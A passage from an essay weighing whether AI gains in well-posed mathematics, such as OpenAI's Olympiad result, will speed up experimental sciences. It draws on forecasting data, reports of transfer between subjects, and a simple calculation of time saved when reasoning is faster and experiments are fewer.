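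A biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has no program to check the answer and must wait for experiments. The question may also be too vague to have a checkable answer. On this view, mathematicians lost their lead to machines early because well-posed problems, though hard for people, were the easiest part of research to automate.

The 2022 tournament gives slight support to this view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants expected physical technology to improve faster than it did. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These figures depend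 on investment and construction as well as research, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI could speed up discovery.

The best reply is that OpenAI's models for the Olympiad and the unit-distance problem weren't specialized for mathematics. Szegedy had argued in 2019 that mathematical reasoning is reasoning in general. Working out the consequences of a precise physical model is mathematics, and so is checking whether a program meets its specification. A system that can find an unexpected argument about number fields might also find one about proteins.

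There is some evidence that the methods behind the Olympiad result transfer to other subjects. The Decoder reports that the same reinforcement learning system also helped to train an agent that uses a computer and a model that came second in a programming contest. But a computer can score a programming contest too, so this shows transfer between subjects where answers are easy to check. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, asked in July 2025 how well the Olympiad result would transfer to other sciences, and OpenAI hadn't answered when The Decoder reported his question.

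The reply is stronger if better reasoning reduces the number of experiments. Suppose a project takes 40 days of thinking and 60 days of laboratory work. A machine that did the thinking instantly would cut the total from 100 days to 60, making the project 1.67 times as fast. If it also halved the number of experiments by choosing them better, the project would take 30 days and be 3.3 times as fast. The number of experiments that good reasoning can save will differ between sciences, and the record in mathematics doesn't measure it, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experimental results.
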